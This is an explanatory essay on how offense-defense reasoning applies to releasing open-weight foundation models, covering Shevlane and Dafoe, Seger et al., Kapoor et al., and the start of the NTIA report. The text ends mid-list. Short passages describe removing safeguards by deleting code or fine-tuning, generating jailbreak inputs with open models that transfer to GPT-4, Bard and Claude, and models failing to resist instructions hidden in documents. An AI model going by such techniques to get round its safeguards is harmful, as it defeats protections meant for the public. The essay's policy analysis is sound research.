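# Offense-defense reasoning in the debate over open-weight foundation models

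## Open weights and the question of who gains from publication

A foundation model is a machine learning model with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or generating images. An open-weight model is a foundation model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Other developers keep their models closed, which means the parameters stay on the developer's servers and users can reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. Publishing a model helps both people who want to do harm with it and people trying to stop them, and researchers disagree about which group gains more.

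Two papers shaped most of the current argument. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that releasing highly capable models will probably favour attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers must measure the risk against what attackers can already do. The dispute began in 2019 over a much weaker model and took its main concepts from computer security and the study of war.

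### What a person holding the weights can do

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts them step by step until the model does its tasks well. Training is the expensive part, and Seger and colleagues put the computing cost for a leading model in 2023 at $10–100 million. The resulting weights are stored in a file that is easy to copy. Someone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the code that specifies its structure) needs only a short program to run the model, which they can write themselves or have a chatbot write.

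Anyone with a model's weights can run it on private hardware without sending data to anyone, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further to change its behavior, and remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues noted that users could remove the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer fully monitor the model or withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that developers of open-weight models do not, by default, see what users do with them. A developer can ask the companies that host its model to watch for abuse, but nobody monitors copies on private machines. It can also ask download sites to stop distributing the weights, but every existing copy will keep working. Weights can leak even when the developer limits their release. In 2023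 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and a week later the weights had leaked onto the internet.

The main alternative to release is structured access, which gives people limited, monitored use of a model without handing over its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes two kinds of control this requires. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users sent text to the model over the internet, and OpenAI could set conditions, monitor their use and revoke their access.

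Shevlane argues for this arrangement by distinguishing know-how from facts. A government can disclose some facts about its arsenal and hide others, but nobody can publish only the harmless part of a working tool. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the final code needed to produce text. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and have the full chatbot.

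Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that this can undo safeguards, as it can with open models. But those developers can still inspect the fine-tuning data and withdraw the service.

### GPT-2 and the language of software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and an unusual ability to write coherent paragraphs. AI researchers normally shared their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

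OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the time between releases let OpenAI study each version's risks and let everyone else adapt.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, discussed the dilemma in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a day after the announcement. He favoured some delay, as in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details. A "zero-day" gives them no chance to prepare. But Howard also estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could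 easily afford but small organisations that might build defences could not. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Other researchers were more confident about publication. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released its code and smaller versions while sharing the largest with researchers who applied. Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the team, defended this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) using threat modelling, the computer security practice of studying the attacks an adversary might use. The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. The same model was also a strong detector of machine-written news. Two master's students at Brown University went further and published their own copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues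 put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the students had never worked on language models before.

By the end of the staged release, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. This left the extent of misuse largely uncertain, because OpenAI had mostly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and skilled criminal groups would be hard to observe. Defences were also limited. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in its August update that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

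In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted that OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure". Its critics took the maxim that "security through obscurity" fails, and the assumption that knowing about an attack is the first step to fixing it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told them that OpenAI's delay was too long because delays for software flaws often last only about a month. These arguments often hold for software, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they applied to AI and wanted a way to check.

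### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is a concept from international relations. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) identifies the common core of its many definitions as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. The earliest writers were thinking of one army taking another country's territory. If attacking is easier than defending, neighbours have more reason to fear each other and to strike first, so the balance might help explain when wars break out. Later writers extended the idea to other kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks.

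Critics complained that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered with a ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe turned the ratio over and generalised it. Suppose a defender has spent D, and let A be the smallest amount an attacker must spend to expect some chosen degree of success. The balance is then

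R = D / A

and a larger R means an easier attack. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, R is one third.

R can change as spending rises. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a related pattern in a simple model of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, where more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough to leave few gaps. They also stressed that any balance holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. There is therefore no reason to expect a single balance for AI as a whole.

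### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe used offense-defense reasoning to ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than it helps defenders. They offered a set of factors to weigh, but no formula.

Counterfactual possession is whether someone would have obtained the knowledge without its publication. Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, and the same is true for defenders. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one disclosed, but redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology.

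Who gains from publication also depends on who can use the knowledge. People have to come across the research, understand it and have the other resources needed to apply it. Another factor is whether knowledge that helps one side can also help the other. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

The remaining factors concern defence alone. Shevlane and Dafoe asked how many more people would work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution is available, and how hard it would be to spread. The owner of a website can fix it in one place, while some remedies require millions of people to change their equipment or habits.

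Nearly all of these factors favor publishing an ordinary software flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. So there is a good case for publishing the flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

Master-key locks are a harder case. In many offices and apartment buildings, each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) showed that anyone with a single ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key, usually in fewer than fifty tries, with a metal file and a handful of blank keys. The attack takes little skill and leaves no trace. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe used the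 case to show that a solution can exist but be too expensive to spread. Counterfactual possession, however, favored publication. Blaze reported that the trick had long circulated among locksmiths and in the underground, and he published partly because he thought the secret was already out. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The framework helps identify what they disagreed about, but it does not specify how much weight each factor should get.

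With a pathogen, there may be no solution to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of research that would help someone manufacture a virus for which vaccines are very hard to make. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) described a real case from 2001. Australian researchers added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Readers worried that the same change to smallpox, a related virus, would defeat the human vaccine. Some experts nonetheless thought the mousepox paper was useful, because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

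Secrecy can also hinder defenders. In 2013 the discoverers of an apparently new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and when other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim that no antitoxin worked.

### Who gains most, and the rule for the whole field

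The factors on the attackers' side imply that people of middling ability gain most from publication, because the least capable cannot use the knowledge and the most capable would have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe called the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends upward to include almost everyone else who can use it. A ready-made program for breaking into computers extends the zone downward to people with hardly any skill.

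An AI release may include a new scientific idea, code and weights, or some combination of these, and each helps a different group. A new idea helps capable groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford the training, the group that Howard's $100,000 estimate left out.

The framework does not count one kind of counterfactual possession. Researchers often defend a release by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe told them to set both arguments aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They said little in defence of this rule, but without it every laboratory could excuse its own release by pointing to the next one's, and all of them would publish without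 weighing the harm.

OpenAI had reasoned differently when it released the second version of GPT-2, listing the likelihood that others would replicate and publish such a model among its considerations. Under the rule, the Brown students' work matters because it is good evidence that attackers with $50,000 could train the model themselves. It is also evidence that someone was bound to publish a copy, but the rule excludes that consideration.

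The rule works only to the extent that laboratories follow it. A laboratory that withholds a model while a rival publishes an equally capable one gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Kapoor and colleagues later proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. That baseline includes much of what Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude.

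### Their tentative conclusion about AI

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often fare worse than software under these factors, mainly because of the weaknesses it exploits. They cited criminals who had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, which no one can patch and few would want to change.

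Detection was the usual reply, but they found two problems with it. Attackers can train a model to evade a detector. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector could spot, the remaining articles were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them. And a detector for faked voices might have to monitor ordinary calls, some of which it would wrongly flag.

Shevlane and Dafoe also considered who would have the knowledge without publication. A large social network has AI researchers on staff who help defend it, and they may well make the discovery first and so gain little from someone else's paper. Some attackers, such as states, might make it too. But Shevlane and Dafoe insisted on counting all wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power. They also weren't reassured when a model was hard to control at present. Within months of some people arguing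 that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, other teams had built models that were easier to direct.

They tentatively concluded from this that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They made no measurements, and most of their examples involve machines imitating people. The argument is weaker for an AI system that finds flaws in software, because defenders can patch those flaws, which is what made disclosure attractive in computer security.

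Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion also does not settle whether openness is good overall, because they counted only deliberate misuse and protection against it. They left out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing, and wrote that such benefits might justify publishing even where attackers gain more than defenders.

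## Seger et al. (2023): why releasing weights may favour attackers

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered their best models only through interfaces they controlled. Seger and colleagues submitted their paper that September. Most of the 22 authors were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The authors included Ben Garfinkel, who had earlier helped to formalise the offense-defense balance. The paper included a disclaimer that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in it. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, told Daniel Filan in an October 2023 interview for AXRP, a podcast about catastrophic risks from AI, that the disclaimer applied to her too.

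The paper concerns a small class of models. Seger told Filan that open-sourcing in general is "overwhelmingly good", and that the worry is about "highly capable" models. Seger and colleagues defined these as foundation models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoided the more common term "frontier model" because a model can remain dangerous after better ones are developed. By "extreme risks" they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They cited one measure of this as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

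Seger et al. conclude that for some models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of releasing the weights may outweigh the benefits. They give four reasons: highly capable models may enable extreme harm, openness helps defenders less than it does in ordinary software, developers cannot undo a release, and other forms of access can provide many of the benefits of open weights.

The evidence for extreme harm was preliminary. Seger et al. were most concerned about biological and chemical weapons and about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic had asked biosecurity experts to test its Claude model, and described the help the model gave to attackers as "likely small today" but possibly serious within two to three years. Seger et al. did not claim that any existing model was too risky to release, and in a footnote they declined to predict how risky the next generation would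 be. Elsewhere they called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable of extreme harm, but they meant this as a precaution, not a forecast.

### Four reasons why defenders gain less than in software

Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing software usually helps defenders, and used Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to explain why AI might differ.

Releasing weights may favour attackers partly because anyone who has them can remove safeguards and fine-tune the model to restore abilities the developer suppressed or to add new ones. Adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter because it takes suitable data, computing power and some training in machine learning. Still, a developer who tests a model only with its safeguards in place has not tested the versions that other people will make.

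Releasing a model's weights also helps attackers find exploits, meaning inputs that get the model to ignore its safeguards, and can expose weaknesses in other models too. The paper cites researchers who used two open-weight models to generate such inputs automatically and found that the method also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Attackers do not always need the weights, though. Filan said his colleagues had found ways to beat a strong program for the board game Go, mainly by trying many moves against it and seeing what confused it. Having the program on their own computers made this faster but was not strictly necessary. Seger took the example to show that outside researchers can do useful safety work through an interface. Filan pointed out that it also shows that an interface gives little protection against people looking for exploits.

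The third reason is that fixes for AI models are slow and partial. Seger told Filan that this was one of the main reasons the balance probably tips towards attackers. A software bug is usually well defined, and a patch removes it. But researchers understand little of how advanced models work internally, so they may not be able to find the source of a failure. Some flaws come from the training data, and nobody can remove every bias from it. Others come from how models work. For example, a language model cannot reliably tell a malicious instruction hidden in a document from ordinary text. Some misuse will also continue until people change their habits or institutions, whatever developers do to the model.

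Finally, fixes often fail to reach the copies of a model that other people have downloaded, altered or built into products. The developer of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, but if the weights are open, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Many people run outdated versions of ordinary software, even though updates usually improve it. They have less reason to install a safety update to an AI model, which often removes functions. Seger and colleagues gave the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and would lose that ability by updating. An attacker has even less reason to update. This account of people's incentives is plausible, but Seger told Filan that she did not know whether people update AI models less often than other software.

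### The cost of running a model

Seger and colleagues addressed the objection that few people have the skill and computing power to misuse a highly capable model. They answered that the number of skilled people is growing and that running a model costs far less than training one. They estimated that training Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, based on the roughly 1.7 million hours of processor time Meta reported and an assumed price of $1–2 per hour. Running the model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. Someone could rent the two processors needed to hold it for about $4 an hour, and at that price $1.7 million would pay for nearly fifty years of continuous use.

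Some kinds of misuse, such as mass-producing propaganda, need many runs and could still be expensive. Others may need only a few, as in the paper's example of an attacker who has to find just one critical vulnerability to disrupt infrastructure. But getting a cheap answer from a model is only one step in most attacks, and the figures don't cover the other things an attacker would need, such as access to the target or a laboratory.

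Recent evidence is mixed on whether hardware needs and running costs would limit attackers. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, far more than most individuals own. But Commey also cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute for a long run on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. At advertised prices, the run would cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

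Training costs also fall over time. Seger and colleagues noted that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000. As costs fall, more attackers can train a comparable model themselves. Withholding weights then delays those attackers but does not stop them, so its value depends on how defenders use the delay.

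### Irreversible release and the alternatives

Developers can do little to correct a mistaken release because they cannot recall published weights. If they withhold a model by mistake, they can still release it later, though its benefits will be delayed. Testing reduces the risk of a mistaken release but cannot remove it, since people sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release.

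Seger and colleagues spent much of the paper on whether developers could provide the benefits of open weights in other ways. The benefits they considered were outside evaluation of models, faster progress, and wider control over AI.

For outside evaluation, Seger et al. suggested giving access to independent auditors and to red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers could also pay members of the public to report safety problems, or release a model in stages through an interface and watch how people use it. Having to keep adding safeguards between stages strongly suggests that people would misuse the weights if they were released, because they could remove those safeguards. But a developer that releases slowly may lose customers to faster rivals, and one that chooses its own auditors may choose lenient ones. Public reporting has had modest results so far. An early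 OpenAI trial drew more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to reveal few problems that its own testers had missed.

The research progress that open weights allow is harder to achieve by other means because different studies need different kinds of access. Measuring what a model can do may require only sending it prompts, but studying its internal workings requires nearly full access. For work that needs deeper access, Seger and colleagues proposed special research interfaces and gated downloads, in which a developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted. They acknowledged that suitable interfaces did not fully exist yet, that gated weights can leak, and that developers might favour researchers who serve their interests. Even independent academics might be able to study only what the developer permits. Seger and colleagues suggested that a body representing several groups should decide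 who gets access.

Seger et al. were more sceptical that open weights spread control over AI. Outsiders can adapt a published model, but few can afford to build the next one, and the original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products. The paper recommends citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and government regulation as more direct ways to share control. These would give the public a say in decisions about AI without providing models that people could run themselves. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines would need a gated download, the alternative to open release most exposed to leaks.

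Seger told Filan that alternatives to releasing weights could preserve "the vast majority" of the benefit for safety research, partly because work on the largest models already requires well-funded institutions. She thought outside evaluation probably gained the most from open weights. These were her impressions, and the paper does not measure how much of the benefit each alternative would preserve. She also said that the alternatives would take more money, organisation and cooperation than publishing the weights, and are worth the effort only when the risks are severe.

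The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that the weights of some models ought to stay unpublished, "at least initially". Better defences may make release safe later.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before releasing weights. This includes letting testers fine-tune the model, since attackers will be able to.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits with less risk.
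4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on when to release each component of a model, such as its weights, code or training data.
5. Governments should oversee open-weight models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through means such as liability, licensing and fines.

Seger and colleagues warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a commercial advantage. They also warned that regulation brings costs and can fall under the influence of the industry it governs. They still thought some government involvement was necessary because developers might not take enough care voluntarily.

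### Three claims of increasing strength

The paper makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that openness is more favourable to attackers in AI than in software. Seger and colleagues were fairly confident of this, and the difficulty of fixing models and updating copies supports it well. But the claim is only comparative, so releasing a model could still help defenders overall, though less than releasing software does.

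A stronger claim is that release helps attackers on balance. Supporting it requires showing that defenders gain less than attackers do, not just less than they would in software. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion "tentative" because the balance varies with the model, its use and the components released, and because defences may improve.

Seger et al. attributed the conclusion to Shevlane and Dafoe but changed its emphasis. They said that release is likely to favour attackers as models grow more capable and complex. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued mainly from the kind of weakness that AI exploits, and had expected release to harm security on net only in a significant fraction of cases.

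The argument from fixes also has a gap, because it mostly concerns repairing the model so that it will not help an attacker. Defenders can also protect the target, for instance by patching the software that runs a power grid, and a released model might help them do it. Filan asked Seger whether, if one person uses AI to create a pathogen, someone else might use it to create a treatment. She said she was wary of an arms race and would rather prevent the misuse, but she gave no firm answer and said she had not written about the question. Seger et al. say that defensive uses of AI were underdeveloped and would be hard to deploy across society. That was a reason for caution in 2023, but it leaves open how the balance would change as those uses improved.

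Later writers have not always kept Seger et al.'s hedge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) states that open-weight models "favor attackers in the offense-defense balance", and notes that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against every threat. But that asymmetry exists whether or not anyone releases a model. Judging whom a release helps requires a comparison with what each side could already do, and Kapoor and colleagues later looked for that comparison when they scored Seger et al.'s treatment of cyberattacks.

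The strongest claim is that the risks of releasing a model's weights outweigh all the benefits. Assessing it requires weighing the harm to security against the other effects of openness, and estimating how much of the benefit alternatives to release could provide. Seger and colleagues said only that the claim "may" be true of some future models.

Commey shows with a simple model why knowing who gains more does not settle the matter. Suppose a group would eventually obtain a substitute for a withheld model, by stealing one, building one or using a rival's. After t years, releasing the model has added this much to the group's expected capability:

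added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate per year at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. The term e^(−λt) is the probability that the group still has no substitute after t years. In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to both sides (q = 1), but λ is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders. If the rates were reversed, the defenders would gain more.

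Neither result is enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. The decision also depends on how much harm or protection each side produces with its new capability, how many casual wrongdoers the release enables, and whether it causes permanent losses. Benefits such as privacy and competition matter too. Commey compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to weights with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Each policy came out best under some combinations. The values were illustrative, so the comparison cannot show which policy is right for an actual model.

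The paper's first recommendation depends on the strongest claim being true of some models, not all, and there is more agreement on that than the public debate suggests. Seger told Filan that she had attended workshops with strong supporters of open-sourcing and with people who wanted to halt AI development. She said every group had come to agree that a model too dangerous to release might one day exist, but they still had to decide how to recognise one.

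## Kapoor, Bommasani et al. (2024): measuring the risk that open weights add

In February 2024, five months after Seger et al., Kapoor and colleagues published a method for judging how much danger an open-weight release adds. The 25 authors came from 16 organisations, including Princeton and Stanford but also Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open-weight models. Their main complaint was that most studies warning about open weights had described how someone might misuse a model, but had not clearly shown that the model gave attackers more than they already had.

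### Five properties and the benefits they bring

The paper starts with five properties of open-weight models: wider access, deeper customisation, use on private machines, no way for the developer to withdraw the model, and little ability to monitor its use.

These properties create risks but also benefits. People outside the developer can decide how a model should behave, instead of accepting one company's rules everywhere. Businesses can adapt a model to confidential data or to a language such as Thai. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire their models. Scientists can also do research that safety filters would block, such as simulating how people behave online, including toxic speech. Journalists and auditors can examine the model directly. Having more models to choose from also makes it less likely that one flaw will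 affect everyone, the way the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in 2018 exposed the many computers that relied on Intel and ARM-based processors.

Kapoor and colleagues qualified most of these benefits. Some research needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models don't usually publish. Those developers also don't get the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models. Open weights are unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips. Nobody had properly measured the economic benefits, so the evidence was limited for the benefits as well as the risks.

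### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a release adds compared with a baseline without the release, in which people still have closed models and existing technology.

A chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if anyone can find the same facts on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from January 2024, one by the RAND Corporation and one by OpenAI, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle to such an attack. The studies tested the models of the time, and a more capable model could give a different result against the same baseline.

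The result also depends on the choice of baseline. An open model might add a lot to what a search engine offers but very little to what a closed model does. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can sometimes get around the safeguards. An analyst who uses a closed model as the baseline therefore has to check how well its safeguards work.

Kapoor, Bommasani et al. adapted their six-step method from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies it to one misuse vector at a time, meaning a specific way of doing harm with a model. An example is spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to its recipient.

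1. Identify the threat, including how an attacker would carry it out and with what resources. A lone scammer and a government agency will work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Personalised scam emails already do some amount of harm without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. Email services and operating systems, for example, already filter out phishing messages.
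4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. If filters catch scam emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, a model that writes such emails may add little.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, by improving old defences or building new ones. AI models may help them do this.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or how far the cost of running them will fall.

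The second and third steps serve much the same purpose as counterfactual possession in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The main change is that Kapoor and colleagues expected an analyst to supply evidence at each step, whereas the earlier framework only listed factors to weigh.

### Scoring seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to existing research. They picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors and judged whether it addressed each step clearly, partially or not at all.

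| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Cyberattacks | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological weapons | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
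| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four of them offered no evidence of marginal risk. Musser's disinformation study, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), is typical. It showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist must also run fake accounts and keep them from being banned, which Kapoor and colleagues thought probably costs far more than the writing.

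The exception was *Generative ML and CSAM* by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they studied. They described existing defences, such as laws and shared databases that help platforms recognise known images. They also gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of the open-weight Stable Diffusion, and explained how large numbers of realistic images would make it harder for police and moderators to find real children being abused. They then described possible new defences and the weaknesses of each. Their work shows that researchers could meet the standard, at least for a harm that was already happening.

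Seger et al. were the cyberattack study. They discussed many kinds of harm, but Kapoor and colleagues scored only their treatment of cybersecurity. It was partial on three steps and absent on the other three:

- Seger et al. identified the threat as the creation of malware (harmful software), but only in broad terms, and they did not say who would create it.
- They did not discuss how common malware attacks already were or how much damage they did.
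- They mentioned some existing defences, such as rewards for people who report software flaws, but did not analyse how well these work.
- They gave no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to malware attacks. They also made no comparison with searching the internet or getting around a closed model's safeguards.
- On new defences, they did not estimate how far their proposals would reduce the risk, or consider language models as a tool for cyberdefence.
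- They called their view of the offense-defense balance tentative, but did not analyse the balance for cybersecurity or state what resources they expected attackers to have.

Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open-weight models increase the risk to society. The scores also don't show that the risk is low, because "absent" can mean either that a study found no marginal risk or that it didn't assess it. Most of Seger et al.'s argument concerned how hard it is to repair and update models, which matters for many kinds of misuse, so a score for malware alone barely tests that argument.

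### A low marginal risk: finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues also analyzed two misuse vectors themselves. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The attackers could range from individual hackers to states.

Attackers already had good tools. Programmers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks it, and free packages such as Metasploit help people test systems for weaknesses. Attackers also need only one flaw to succeed. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that a single flaw does not expose everything.

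Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer in this respect. The developer of a closed model can see what its users ask, but it may not be able to tell attackers from programmers, because both ask the model to look for flaws in code. They gave the closed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, and both models found it.

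Google had used language models for new defences, improving its fuzzing of open-source software and explaining what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can analyse more signals at machine speed. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

The conclusion relies on three explicit assumptions: defenders will keep having better access to the best tools, they will invest in using them, and better models will not dramatically change the offense-defense balance. All three are predictions about a fast-moving technology, and evidence from 2024 could not confirm them.

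The example also doesn't answer Seger et al. directly. Kapoor and colleagues had scored Seger et al. on malware, and they describe malware creation as a separate risk that "requires separate analysis". They also criticise researchers for lumping different cyber threats together. A low marginal risk for finding flaws doesn't show how much open-weight models help people write malware.

### A considerable marginal risk: intimate images

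The other example was digitally altered intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made without their consent. The people who make them are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets include public figures and people they know.

People had used Photoshop to make fake sexualised images for years before foundation models, and a Telegram bot built on older machine learning had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Existing defences were weak. The software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, so most of the effort went into getting platforms to remove the images.

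Kapoor and colleagues documented ways that open-weight models had worsened the problem of non-consensual intimate imagery. Someone can fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person and share the result for people with no technical skill to use. Developers of closed image generators can enforce safeguards against this, but users of open-weight ones can easily remove the safeguards. Several incidents had already occurred, including one involving teenage girls in Spain.

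New defences looked hard to build. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on models specially tuned for this purpose and on distribution of the images. But people can share images through anonymous or encrypted channels, and the old models would still work even if future ones had strong safeguards.

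The two cases differ largely in what defenders can do with the same technology. A programmer can use a model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker does, but the target of a fake image gains nothing from having an image generator. Withholding weights is also of limited use in the second case, because refusing to release the next image model would not remove the ones people already have.

### What the method leaves out

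Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. It does not compare the marginal risk with the benefits of a release, or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself. It covers known kinds of misuse but not unforeseen risks. It can show that developers and social media platforms need to act together, but cannot make them do so. In a footnote, they also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative.

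In their policy advice, Kapoor, Bommasani et al. put much of the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They said governments should fund independent research and consider further measures once it has shown a significant marginal risk. Their example of such a measure was protecting the targets of attacks rather than restricting models. They also opposed making developers responsible for everything people do with their models, because developers of open-weight models can do little to monitor or prevent it. Seger et al. wanted developers to act cautiously before there was evidence of significant marginal risk.

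### The US government's report

The US government soon used the idea of marginal risk. An October 2023 executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. The report quotes Kapoor and colleagues' definition and applies the same approach to benefits.

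NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is different in size for open-weight models than for closed ones.
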